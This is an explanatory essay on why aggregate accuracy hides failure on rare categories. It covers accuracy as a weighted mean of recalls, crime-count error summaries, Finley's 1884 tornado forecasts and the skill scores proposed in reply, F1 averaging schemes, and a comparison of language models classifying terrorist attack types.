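# Evaluating predictive models on rare categories: why aggregate accuracy hides failure

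## How an overall score is built from category scores

Many predictive models distinguish between categories. A hospital model may sort scans into several diagnoses, and a police model may forecast how many thefts and how many homicides a city will record next month. The people who build and buy these models mostly judge them by one overall score, which makes it easy to compare two models or two versions of the same model. This works well enough when the categories are about equally common. When one category is much rarer than the rest, a model can earn an excellent overall score and still miss nearly every case in that category. Giving every category the same weight creates a different problem, because a few chance events in the rarest category can then change the overall score substantially.

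The hospital model does classification, which means giving each case a label. The police model does count forecasting, which means predicting the number of events of each kind in each month. Crime researchers do both. In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) divided Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia into cells of 0.2 square kilometres, trained a neural network to predict crime in each cell twelve hours ahead, and scored it as a classifier. A budget officer who wants to know how many robberies to expect in March needs a count instead. In both tasks, a category is a kind of case or event, such as burglary or homicide. Machine-learning papers usually call it a class. A rare category has few cases compared with the others in the same data.

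A high score on the cases a model learned from is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones, so evaluators hold back some cases, or some months of data, from training and score the model on this test set. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial aimed largely at biomedical researchers, reserves the word "test" for data that play no role in developing the model. In one of its constructed scenarios, a model scored 92% on a test set that its developers had used to help make fifty choices, but 86% on untouched data.

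### Accuracy, recall and precision

The same tutorial has an invented example that is useful for the basic definitions. A model sorts 100 cases into categories A, B and C. Each row of the table holds the cases that truly belong to one category, and each column holds the cases the model assigned to one category.

| True category | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C | Cases | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
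| A | 45 | 3 | 2 | 50 | 90.0% |
| B | 5 | 25 | 0 | 30 | 83.3% |
| C | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 83.3% | 73.5% | 83.3% | | |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model labels correctly. The correct ones lie on the diagonal, 45 + 25 + 10, so accuracy here is 80%. Recall belongs to a single category: of the cases that truly belong to it, the share the model finds. Category C has 20 cases and the model finds 10 of them, hence 50%. Precision also belongs to a single category but starts from the model's labels: of the cases the model assigns to a category, the share that belong to it. The model put the label C on 12 cases and was right about 10, which makes 83.3%. Someone who acts on the label C will therefore seldom go wrong, while someone who needs to catch every C will miss half of them. Neither fact is recoverable from the 80%. (F1, a common single figure for one category,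 is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall.)

The base rate is how often an event or category occurs in the population under study. Category C has a base rate of 20%. Real rare categories have far lower base rates, which depend on the population chosen. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), which compiles reports from American police agencies, gives a 2025 murder rate of 4.1 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 1,144.1 for larceny-theft, 238.0 for aggravated assault and 49.4 for robbery. The base rate of murder is therefore roughly 0.3% for a model that labels those four crimes, but about 0.004% for a model that flags people among all inhabitants.

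### Accuracy as a weighted sum of recalls

Accuracy looks like a single fact about a model, but it is an average of the recalls, and each category's weight in that average is its share of the test set:

accuracy = sum over all categories of (share of cases × recall)

A category's recall is its correct cases divided by its cases, and its share is its cases divided by all cases. Multiplying the two cancels the category's size and leaves its correct cases divided by all cases. Adding these products over the categories gives all correct cases divided by all cases, which is accuracy. *Dynamic Adaptive Optimization for Effective Sentiment Analysis Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same proof for any number of categories. In the example above, 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 83.3% + 0.2 × 50% comes to 80%. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) states this formula alongside a similar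 one for precision, in which each category's precision is weighted by the share of cases the model gave that label, and the sum is again accuracy.

Weighting each category's score by its share of the test set does little harm when the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, but it can hide failure on a category that makes up only 1%, or 10 cases in a test set of 1,000.

| Category | Cases | Share | Recall | Correct cases | Points of accuracy |
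|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 882 | 88.2 |
| Uncommon | 90 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 63 | 6.3 |
| Rare | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.00 | | 946 | 94.6 |

The model's accuracy is 94.6%, but it finds only one rare case in ten, and the plain mean of its three recalls is 59%. Raising recall in the rare category from 0.10 to 1.00 would add nine correct cases, or 0.9 points of accuracy. Raising recall in the common category from 0.98 to 0.99 would also add nine. Accuracy alone therefore gives a developer no reason to prefer the first improvement, and missing every rare case would lower accuracy by only 0.1 points.

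The weights come from the data, so accuracy changes when the mix of cases changes, even if the model behaves exactly as before. With the same three recalls, accuracy drops to 72% on a test set of 500, 300 and 200 cases, and to 59%, the plain mean of the recalls, when the categories are equal in size. Opitz (2024) explains more generally in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that accuracy estimates the chance of a correct prediction in one particular data set, while mean recall is the accuracy one would get after rescaling all categories to the same size. An accuracy figure reported without the category shares is therefore hard to apply to another hospital or city.

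Imbalance by itself does not make accuracy misleading. Accuracy minus mean recall equals the sum, over categories, of (share − 1/K) × recall, where share is the category's fraction of all cases and K is the number of categories. If recall is the same in every category, the difference is zero, however uneven the shares. Accuracy exceeds mean recall only when the model generally does worse on the categories with few cases, and whether models do so has to be tested.

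Models often do worse on rare categories than their overall accuracy suggests. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared three pretrained models that sort individual cells into types, on three data sets. In all nine combinations, overall accuracy was higher than recall on the rare cell types, those below 5% of the data. In one data set the largest type had 2,822 training cells for every one in the smallest. The paper attributes the gap to the imbalance itself, because it appeared with every model. The results don't fully establish that cause, but it is plausible, since the smallest types in two of the three data sets had fewer than ten training cells.

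The weighting also affects which version of a model researchers keep. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) tests models that recognise ten disorders from photographs of faces, and reports mean recall over the ten disorders as well as accuracy over all images. For each training run, however, the researchers kept the version with the highest overall accuracy, so the disorders with the most images counted most in choosing the version whose rare-disorder performance they reported. They also chose that version using the same images they used for the reported scores, so by the standard of Baygin and colleagues those images were not a test set.

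### The same arithmetic for counts

A count forecast is scored by its distance from the actual count, rather than by whether each case is correct. Combining the category scores still requires choosing weights. The following example is an invented month in one city.

| Crime | Actual | Forecast | Absolute error | Error as % of actual | Share of all absolute error | Share of the summed percentages |
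|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1,000 | 960 | 40 | 4% | 57% | 3% |
| Assault | 400 | 384 | 16 | 4% | 23% | 3% |
| Robbery | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 14% | 16% |
| Homicide | 4 | 8 | 4 | 100% | 6% | 78% |
| All | 1,454 | 1,392 | 70 | | 100% | 100% |

The invented month has realistic proportions, with 250 thefts for each homicide, compared with about 280 in the FBI's national rates. The City of San Antonio (2026) recorded 20,762 larcenies, 15,043 assault offences, 618 robberies and 51 murders from January to June 2026, or about 400 larcenies for each murder.

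*Think Globally, Act Locally* (2019) gives formulas for two obvious ways to reduce the table to one number. The first divides the sum of the absolute errors by the total number of actual events, which gives 70 / 1,454, or 4.8%. This is a pooled score, computed over all events together. The second is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the plain mean of the crimes' percentage errors, which gives (4 + 4 + 20 + 100) / 4, or 32%. A summary of the same forecast for the same month could therefore report either 4.8% or 32%.

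Both numbers are correct, and the last two columns show why they differ. Homicide accounts for 6% of the total absolute error but 78% of the summed percentages, while theft accounts for 57% and 3%. The pooled figure is an average of the four percentage errors, weighted by each crime's share of all events, just as accuracy is a weighted average of recalls. A forecast of eight homicides where four occurred is wrong by a factor of two but adds less than 0.3 points to the pooled error.

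The mean of the percentages has the opposite weakness, because one case in a rare category can change it by ten points or more. If the city had recorded five homicides that month instead of four, with everything else unchanged, the mean would have fallen from 32% to 22%. With three homicides, it would have risen to 49%. The pooled error would have stayed between 4.7% and 4.9%. The forecasting method would have been no better or worse in any of these cases.

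A third summary, the error in the city total, looks the best but is the least informative, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The forecast total is 1,392 against an actual 1,454, so it is off by 62 crimes, or 4.3%. The absolute error is larger, at 70 crimes, because the four surplus homicides cancel four of the missing thefts, assaults and robberies in the total. The cancellation is small here only by luck. If the forecast for assault had been 16 too high instead of 16 too low, the total would have been off by 30 crimes, or 2.1%, though the error in each category would have been just as large. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, reports the direction of error separately for each sales series because forecasts that are too high in one region can offset those that are too low in another.

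Frequent categories dominate any score that pools all cases or events, so such a score can look good while the model fails on the rare ones. With an equal-weight mean of percentage errors, rare categories have the most influence, and a few events can make a model that is good nearly everywhere look poor. Mean recall in classification is also somewhat sensitive to a few rare cases. In the test set of 1,000 cases, one more correct case in the rare category raises mean recall by 3.3 points, while one more in the common category raises it by less than 0.04 points.

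### Why the rare categories matter

Pooled scores can hide failure on rare categories, which are often the reason for building the model. Accuracy weights every mistake equally. *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) illustrates this with self-rated health, where predicting "very good" for a person whose health is "very poor" counts the same as predicting "poor". Pooled error in counts likewise gives a missed theft and a missed homicide equal weight, which few people who use crime forecasts would accept.

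*Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026) puts a monetary value on this difference for England and Wales. The 673 homicides that year made up less than 0.01% of crimes against individuals but almost 4% of the total cost of those crimes, at about £3.3 million each. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026), which uses newer figures for police time, raises the cost of a homicide to £3.8 million, about 2,000 times the £1,840 for a theft from the person. For the United States, RAND's *In Broad Daylight* estimates that murder made up about 0.14% of seven serious crimes in 2010 but 44% of their total cost of $301 billion.

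Much of the range from 4% to 44% comes from what the estimates include. The British total takes in fraud, cybercrime and offences that nobody reported to the police, while RAND counts only seven crimes and puts the cost of a murder at about $9 million. Still, in both countries homicide's share of the harm is hundreds of times its share of the cases. The costs do not support equal weights either. Commercial theft has the lowest unit cost (£570) of the six business crimes that Haslam and colleagues priced, but the second-highest total cost (£5.5 billion), because there were 9.6 million thefts.

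## Comparing a model with a forecast that never predicts the rare event

Accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how an uninformed forecaster would have scored on the same data. In the invented test set of 1,000 cases, the model's accuracy was 94.6%, but labelling every case "common" would have given 90%. A useful model ought to beat a simple baseline like this, but when an event is rare enough, a baseline that never predicts it can be more accurate than a skilled forecaster. The standard example is a set of tornado forecasts from 1884.

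### Finley's tornado forecasts

John Park Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the country's weather stations. From March to May 1884 he issued forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, generally twice a day. Each forecast stated whether conditions in a district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. A tornado forecast counted as correct only if a funnel-shaped cloud passed clearly inside the district during that period. Murphy (1996) pooled the published monthly figures into one table in *The Finley Affair*.

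| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, an accuracy of 96.6%. His precision on tornadoes was 28%, because 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms. His recall was 55%, because he missed 23 of the 51 occasions with a tornado.

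Two months after Finley published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%. Someone signing only as "G" had already written in *Science* that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was Gilbert, though there is no proof.

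Finley and the "never" baseline both get the 2,680 correct "no tornado" forecasts. Finley adds his 28 hits, while the baseline adds the 72 occasions when he raised a false alarm. A forecaster is therefore more accurate than the baseline only with more hits than false alarms, which means a precision above 50%. Finley achieved this in his eight-hour forecasts for May, when he forecast ten tornadoes and was right about eight, so his accuracy was 98.6% against 97.5% for the baseline. Gilbert's statement that the uniform forecast beat Finley in every period, which Halbert (2021) reprints in *Library Series*, is true of each calendar month but not of these forecasts.

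A precision of 50% is a strict standard for a storm warning. Tornadoes occurred on under 2% of occasions, and residents of a threatened district would probably want to know that the chance had risen to 28%.

Accuracy can improve when a forecaster discards forecasts of the rare event at random. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, supposes that Finley had flipped a coin after each tornado forecast and kept the forecast only if the coin landed heads. That would leave about 14 hits and 37 false alarms. Recall would fall from 55% to 27%, but accuracy would rise from 96.6% to 97.4%.

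### The argument against accuracy

The case against accuracy as a measure of forecasting skill has five premises:

1. Accuracy gives the same credit for every correct forecast, whether of a tornado or of none.
2. Tornadoes were so rare that "no tornado" was right 98.2% of the time, even from someone who knew nothing about the weather.
3. Always forecasting "no tornado" therefore had higher accuracy than Finley's forecasts.
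4. Finley could to some degree tell dangerous occasions from quiet ones.
5. A measure of skill should not rank a forecaster with some ability to tell them apart below one with none.

Accuracy therefore does not measure skill for these forecasts. The first three premises are arithmetic, and there is strong evidence for the fourth, which is a claim about Finley. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts but only 0.9% of his other forecasts. Stephenson calculates that random forecasts with the same totals would have produced about 2 hits instead of 28, and finds the association about twelve standard errors from zero. That figure is too high because neighbouring districts on the same day are not independent, but luck is still a very poor explanation.

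The fifth premise is debatable. Finley made 95 errors, while always forecasting no tornado would have produced 51, so someone who loses as much from a false alarm as from a missed tornado would do better to ignore him. For that person, accuracy ranks the two forecasts correctly. The argument shows only that accuracy is a poor measure of how well a forecaster distinguishes tornado occasions from others, and Stephenson warns that Finley's skill does not imply that his forecasts were useful to anyone. However, few people would treat the two errors as equally serious, and C. S. Peirce's reply to Finley already included a formula for the average profit per prediction.

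### Gilbert's two ratios

Gilbert, Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed replacements for accuracy within about six months. Their formulas use only the four counts in Finley's table: hits (a = 28), false alarms (b = 72), misses (c = 23) and correct forecasts of no tornado (d = 2,680), which total n = 2,803.

Gilbert's first measure, the ratio of verification, drops the easy cases altogether:

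a / (a + b + c) = 28 / 123 = 0.228

The count d does not appear, so "never" scores zero. Gilbert was still dissatisfied, because some hits happen by luck, and luck produces more of them when the event is common. He estimated the number of lucky hits by supposing that the forecaster had scattered the 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions. Since tornadoes occurred on 51 of those occasions, the expected number is

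e = 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8

His second measure, the ratio of success, takes these lucky hits out of both the numerator and the denominator:

(a − e) / (a + b + c − e) = 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.216

Correcting for chance hardly matters for tornadoes, but it matters a great deal for a common event. Murphy describes 154 forecasts that H. H. Clayton published in 1889 from Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts. They predicted fair weather 99 times and were right 85 of those times. Fair weather occurred 103 times in all. Gilbert's first ratio is 0.73 for these forecasts. Chance alone would have produced about 66 of the 85 hits, and correcting for them lowers the ratio to 0.37.

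Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, objected that Gilbert's method counted a tornado just outside the forecast district twice against the forecaster, once as a false alarm and once as a miss. For Finley's forecasts of June 1885, Gilbert's first ratio came to 15%. Hazen gave partial credit according to distance and got 49%. His weights were a working guess, so the 49% deserves little trust, but his objection to the double counting is sound. Hazen also doubted that every tornado had been reported, and Finley had called his own reports incomplete. Stephenson thinks the sparse network of observers is the most likely reason Finley forecast almost twice as many tornadoes as people recorded. Some of the 72 false alarms may therefore have been correct forecasts of unreported tornadoes, and no formula applied to the four counts can adjust for that.

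### Peirce's score

Peirce, the logician and philosopher, started from a thought experiment. An infallible witness answers a share i of the questions. An ignorant witness answers the rest, saying "tornado" at some fixed rate j whatever the weather. Recall is then the infallible witness's share plus the ignorant witness's lucky hits. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of quiet occasions for which the forecast was "tornado", comes from the ignorant witness alone:

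recall = i + (1 − i) × j

false alarm rate = (1 − i) × j

Subtracting the second line from the first removes j and leaves the share of questions that went to the infallible witness, which Peirce took as the measure of success:

i = a / (a + c) − b / (b + d) = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's table is what one would expect if an infallible witness had answered 52% of the questions and someone guessing at random had answered the rest, saying "tornado" about 5.5% of the time. Peirce's score is that 52%. With two categories, it also equals the sum of the two recalls minus one, so it ranks forecasts exactly as mean recall does.

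### Doolittle's score and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Doolittle began with the product of precision and recall, 0.28 × 0.549 = 0.154, and then took Gilbert's lucky hits out of every term:

(a − e) / (a + b − e) × (a − e) / (a + c − e) = 26.2/98.2 × 26.2/49.2 = 0.142

He concluded from the ratio of 0.142 to 0.154 that 92.3% of Finley's success in forecasting tornadoes was skill and 7.7% was chance. For the forecasts of no tornado, the same method gave 14.7% skill and 85.3% chance, so it attributed most of the correct forecasts in Finley's 96.6% to chance.

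The product simplifies to (ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]. Removing the square from the numerator and taking the square root of the denominator gives the ordinary correlation between forecast and outcome, with "tornado" coded as 1 and "no tornado" as 0. Machine-learning researchers call this the Matthews correlation coefficient. It runs from −1 to 1, and for Finley it is 0.377. The unsquared form is the better one to report because squaring removes the sign. Doolittle showed that a forecaster who was wrong every time would get a perfect 1 on his score, whereas the Matthews coefficient would be −1. The "never" forecast makes both formulas 0/0, which analysts usually set to zero.

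In 1888 Doolittle also corrected accuracy itself for chance. Random forecasts with Finley's totals would have been right 94.74% of the time, so Finley achieved (96.61 − 94.74) / (100 − 94.74), or 0.355, of the possible improvement over chance. Doolittle claimed no scientific value for this figure. He thought Finley was wrong to average the success rates of very different kinds of prediction, and that correcting the average for chance only made its worthlessness "less apparent".

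### Why the scores disagree

| Score | Finley's result | Names in use now |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's ratio of verification | 0.228 | threat score, critical success index |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | 0.216 | Gilbert skill score, equitable threat score |
| Peirce's score | 0.523 | Peirce skill score, true skill statistic, Hanssen–Kuipers score |
| Doolittle's score of 1885 | 0.142 | square of the Matthews correlation coefficient |
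| Doolittle's score of 1888 | 0.355 | Heidke skill score |

The scores differ mostly because their denominators differ. Finley had 26.2 more hits than expected by chance, and every score in the table except the first can be written in terms of that number. Gilbert's corrected ratio divides it by 121.2, the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast or seen, minus the hits expected by chance. That denominator includes all 72 false alarms. Peirce's score divides the same 26.2 by 50.1, slightly less than the 51 tornado occasions. Doolittle's first score multiplies two fractions below one, so it is smaller than either of them. A Peirce score of 0.5 and a Gilbert ratio of 0.2 can therefore describe the same forecasts, and neither can be read as a percentage of "success" unless the reader knows its formula.

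The scores can also rank two sets of forecasts differently. This happens with Finley's eight-hour forecasts for April and May, which each had 14 tornado occasions.

| | Hits | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Gilbert's first ratio | Peirce | Doolittle (1885) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11 | 14 | 79% | 44% | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| May | 8 | 2 | 57% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

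April is better on Peirce's score and May is better on the other two. In April Finley caught three more tornadoes but also raised twelve more false alarms. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and each score implicitly weights that harm differently.

Peirce's score favours April because false alarms barely affect it when events are rare. It divides them by the number of quiet occasions, which is 2,752 in Finley's table, so his 72 false alarms, more than the number of tornadoes seen, take only 0.026 off his recall of 0.549. Doubling them to 144 would cut his precision from 28% to 16% and Gilbert's first ratio from 0.228 to 0.144, but Peirce's score would fall only from 0.523 to 0.497. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from Australian weather researchers, explains that the score tends toward recall when correct "no" forecasts dominate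 the table. It is therefore a poor guide for anyone who has to act on the alarms.

The same feature is an advantage when comparing data sets. Recall uses only the occasions with tornadoes and the false alarm rate uses only those without, so changing the proportion of tornadoes does not by itself change Peirce's score. *Supercell environments using GridRad-Severe and the HRRR* (2025), a study of tornado-producing storms, uses the score because its data sets differ in how often tornadoes occur. Precision and Gilbert's ratios would change with the base rate even if recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same.

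Many of the modern names come from people who rediscovered the formulas. Murphy traces the threat score to a 1949 paper on rain forecasts and the critical success index to severe-weather work in 1975. Paul Heidke published the score now named after him in 1926, almost forty years after Doolittle. Beh notes that Gilbert's first ratio is the same as Jaccard's similarity coefficient, which began in the study of Alpine plants, and that Peirce's score is the same as Youden's J, a 1950 index for diagnostic tests. The 2024 paper on *scores*, a Python package for evaluating forecasts, still cites Gilbert's and Peirce's 1884 articles.

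### More than two kinds of event

All of these scores apply to a single yes-or-no question. Doolittle considered extending them to several kinds of event, where exactly one must happen, and decided that "no single numerical expression can be a proper solution". Peirce wrote that he had a solution, which would assign different values to different kinds of mistake, but he did not print it.

Doolittle's scepticism has held up well. Stephenson notes that fully describing forecasts of M categories, as proportions, takes M² − 1 numbers, which is 3 for Finley's two categories, 8 for three and 35 for six. A single number therefore leaves out much more as categories are added, and someone has to choose what to leave out. Murphy reviewed a century of attempts and found that all of them relied on simplifying assumptions, restrictive conditions or arbitrary weights.

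Clayton's Blue Hill forecasts sorted the weather into six kinds, from fair to heavy rain and snow, and were right 106 times out of 154, or 69%. Forecasting "fair" every time would have been right 103 times, or 67%. But Clayton's forecasts caught 13 of 17 periods of rain, and constant "fair" would have caught none. The 69% also doesn't show that his forecasts caught only 2 of 10 periods of snow. Clayton recommended printing the whole table of forecasts against outcomes, because it showed where the predictions were failing. For a single figure, he averaged Gilbert's corrected ratio over the kinds of weather, weighting each by its frequency, and got 37%. He then argued that the weights should reflect importance instead, even if they had to be somewhat arbitrary.

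## F1 for each category, and ways of averaging the scores

Clayton's advice to print the whole table is still good, but it is hard to compare two models from tables with nine or fifty categories each. Machine-learning papers therefore usually compute an F1 score for each category and average the scores into one figure. Several averages are in use. They can rank the same two models differently, and one of them is normally equal to accuracy.

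### F1 for one category

F1 is the harmonic mean of a category's precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A model with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the plain mean of the two is 0.55. Writing precision and recall as counts gives a simpler form:

F1 = 2 × correct / (cases + labels)

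Here "cases" is the number of cases that truly belong to the category, and "labels" is the number of cases the model gave that label. The next table shows the model's errors on the earlier invented test set of 1,000 cases, where its accuracy was 94.6%.

| True category | Labelled common | Labelled uncommon | Labelled rare | Cases | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 882 | 15 | 3 | 900 | 0.98 | 0.971 |
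| Uncommon | 26 | 63 | 1 | 90 | 0.70 | 0.746 |
| Rare | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.133 |
| Labels | 916 | 79 | 5 | 1,000 | | |
| Precision | 0.963 | 0.797 | 0.200 | | | |

The model labeled 5 cases as rare and was right about 1 of them. There were 10 rare cases, so F1 for the rare category is 2 × 1 / (10 + 5), or 0.133.

Like Gilbert's first ratio, F1 does not count the cases that the model correctly left out of the category. If Gilbert's ratio is G, F1 is 2G / (1 + G), so the two always rank models in the same order for a single category. Finley's F1 on tornadoes is 0.371. F1 also counts missed cases and false labels equally, so a model with ten misses and no false labels gets the same F1 as a model with ten false labels and no misses, if both have the same number of correct labels.

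### Four averages

Suppose a second model finds six of the ten rare cases instead of one, but also puts the rare label on 40 additional common cases. Everything else stays the same.

| Average | How to compute it | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | add up correct labels, false labels and misses over all categories, then compute one F1 | 0.946 | 0.911 |
| Weighted F1 | mean of the F1 scores, each weighted by the category's share of cases | 0.943 | 0.925 |
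| Macro F1 | plain mean of the F1 scores | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| Balanced accuracy | plain mean of the recalls | 0.593 | 0.745 |

Model 1 has the higher micro F1, because micro F1 rises with the number of cases labelled correctly. It also has the higher weighted F1, which uses the same category shares as accuracy and seldom adds much to it. Opitz proves that adding a correctly labelled case to the test set can lower weighted F1. For example, if a test set has 990 common and 10 rare cases, and a model gives the rare label to 100 cases and is right about 5 of them, its weighted F1 is 0.9385. Adding one more rare case, correctly labelled, lowers the score to 0.9379, because the extra case gives slightly more weight to a category where the model does badly.

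Balanced accuracy is the mean recall used in earlier sections, and it is much higher for Model 2. With K categories, random guessing scores 1/K on average, and so does always giving the same label. Balanced accuracy has the same weakness as Peirce's score. Model 2 is wrong 44 of the 50 times it uses the rare label, but this barely lowers its balanced accuracy, because 40 extra errors among 900 common cases reduce recall on those cases by only 4.4 points.

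Macro F1 penalises those false labels. The rare category's recall rises from 0.10 to 0.60, but its F1 rises only from 0.133 to 0.200, so Model 2 is slightly ahead. However, macro F1 depends on the mix of cases because precision does. Opitz shows that changing the mix alone can move mean precision by almost 1 − 1/K. Macro F1 scores from test sets with different proportions are therefore not directly comparable, even though each score weights all categories equally.

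### Micro averages and accuracy

If each case has one true label and the model gives it one label, every wrong case is both a miss for its true category and a false label for the category the model chose. The total numbers of misses and false labels across all categories are therefore equal. Model 1 has 946 correct labels, 54 misses and 54 false labels, so its micro precision and micro recall are both 946 / 1,000, and so is their harmonic mean, micro F1. All three always equal accuracy for this kind of data, so reporting them alongside accuracy adds no information.

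Prati (2026), an October paper in *aggmetrics* on a software package for averaging scores, describes worse cases, which come from scores that give credit for correct rejections. Evaluators often turn a ten-category problem into ten yes-or-no questions per case. A model that puts a case in the wrong category gets eight of the ten answers right and two wrong, one for the true category and one for the category it chose. A model that is wrong about every case therefore scores 0.800 on the share of correct yes-or-no answers. Its pooled Matthews correlation coefficient is −0.111, although a reader would expect −1.

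Pooling can also produce a value that no weighting of the categories would give. For precision, recall and F1, the micro average always lies between the scores of the best and worst categories. Prati points out that the pooled value can be higher than the value for every category when the measure is the Matthews coefficient or the yes-or-no form of balanced accuracy (the mean of a category's recall and the share of other cases the model correctly leaves out). The package prints a warning when this happens, and also when a category's score is undefined. Precision is 0/0 if the model never uses a label, and software may count that as zero, count it as one or leave the category out. This choice matters most for rare categories, whose labels a model is likely never to use.

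### Two formulas with the name macro F1

Macro F1 in the table above is the mean of the categories' F1 scores. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) instead defines it as the harmonic mean of the categories' mean precision and mean recall. For Model 1, this second definition gives 0.622, compared with 0.617 for the first. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, prove that the second score is never lower than the first and that the gap can approach 0.5.

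One of their examples has 10,200 cases in two categories. The model correctly labels all 100 cases in category A but only 100 of the 10,100 in category B, labeling the other 10,000 as A. Category A has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.01, and category B has the reverse. Each category has an F1 of about 0.02, so the mean F1 is also about 0.02. But mean precision and mean recall are both about 0.505, and so is their harmonic mean. A paper could truthfully report that harmonic mean as its macro F1, even though the model labels only about 2% of cases correctly.

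The two formulas give the same result only when precision equals recall in every category, and they can rank models differently. In another example from Opitz and Burst, biasing a model towards one category raises the F1 of the averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the mean of the F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.48. The gap is usually under two points for models that make ordinary mistakes, but models with very uneven errors are common when categories are unbalanced, which is when people tend to use macro F1. Opitz and Burst ask researchers at least to state which formula they used, and recommend the mean of the F1 scores, which the rest of this section uses.

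### Nine types of terrorist attack

Political scientists use language models to sort news summaries of violent incidents into types. Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, asked whether they need a specialised model for this. ConfliBERT is a small language model pretrained on 33 million tokens (word fragments) of text about armed conflict. Meher fine-tuned ModernBERT, a general model, on labelled incidents to make a rival, Confli-mBERT. The labels came from the Global Terrorism Database, which has nine attack types. Meher used the 170,623 incidents before 2017 for training and the 37,709 later ones for testing. An incident can have more than one type, so the test incidents carry 40,656 labels.

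ConfliBERT had an accuracy of 79.34% and Confli-mBERT 75.46%. The F1 scores by type are:

| Attack type | Labels in test set | Share | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 14,578 | 35.9% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Armed assault | 10,365 | 25.5% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Unknown | 4,328 | 10.6% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Attack on a facility | 4,176 | 10.3% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Kidnapping | 3,523 | 8.7% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
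| Assassination | 2,990 | 7.4% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Unarmed assault | 309 | 0.8% | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Barricade with hostages | 233 | 0.6% | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Hijacking | 154 | 0.4% | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The three rarest types make up 1.7% of the labels, and Confli-mBERT's F1 on them is about half of ConfliBERT's. Confli-mBERT found 40 of the 154 hijackings, while ConfliBERT found 98. Anyone using Confli-mBERT to count hijackings would get a badly wrong answer, and would not expect this from the 75.46% or the four-point gap.

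The choice of average changes the ranking as well. Meher also ran the models on a sample of 2,000 test incidents, alongside ConflLlama, a larger fine-tuned model, and several general-purpose models that had only a prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | 79.70% | 0.831 | 0.708 |
| Confli-mBERT | 75.80% | 0.797 | 0.580 |
| ConflLlama | 72.85% | 0.759 | 0.610 |
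| Gemini 3 Flash (prompt only) | 65.85% | 0.730 | 0.602 |

Gemini 3 Flash was almost ten points less accurate than Confli-mBERT but had a higher macro F1, which gives rare types such as hijackings and barricades as much weight as bombings. Its F1 on hijackings was 0.77, the best of any model, compared with 0.43 for Confli-mBERT. On barricades it scored 0.38 and Confli-mBERT scored zero. The sample had only 8 incidents of one of these two types and 12 of the other, so a few incidents could change which model has the higher macro F1.

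Micro F1 differs from accuracy here because the models make nine separate yes-or-no predictions for each incident, so an incident may get two labels or none.

### Where the accuracy gap comes from

Meher writes that the gap between the two models "concentrates almost entirely in rare event categories". This is roughly true of the gap in F1 scores, apart from assassination, but not of the 3.9-point gap in accuracy.

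Accuracy in this study is the share of incidents for which all nine answers are right. ConfliBERT classified roughly 29,920 incidents correctly and Confli-mBERT about 28,460, a difference of about 1,460. A single false label makes an incident wrong even if the model also gave it the correct label, so rare types could in principle lower accuracy by more than their frequency suggests, through false alarms as well as misses.

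The number of errors of each kind follows from the study's counts of correct labels and its precision figures.

| Errors | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare types, missed | 325 | 516 | 191 |
| Rare types, false labels | 132 | 312 | 180 |
| Six frequent types, missed | 7,893 | 7,967 | 74 |
| Six frequent types, false labels | about 5,150 | about 7,680 | about 2,530 |

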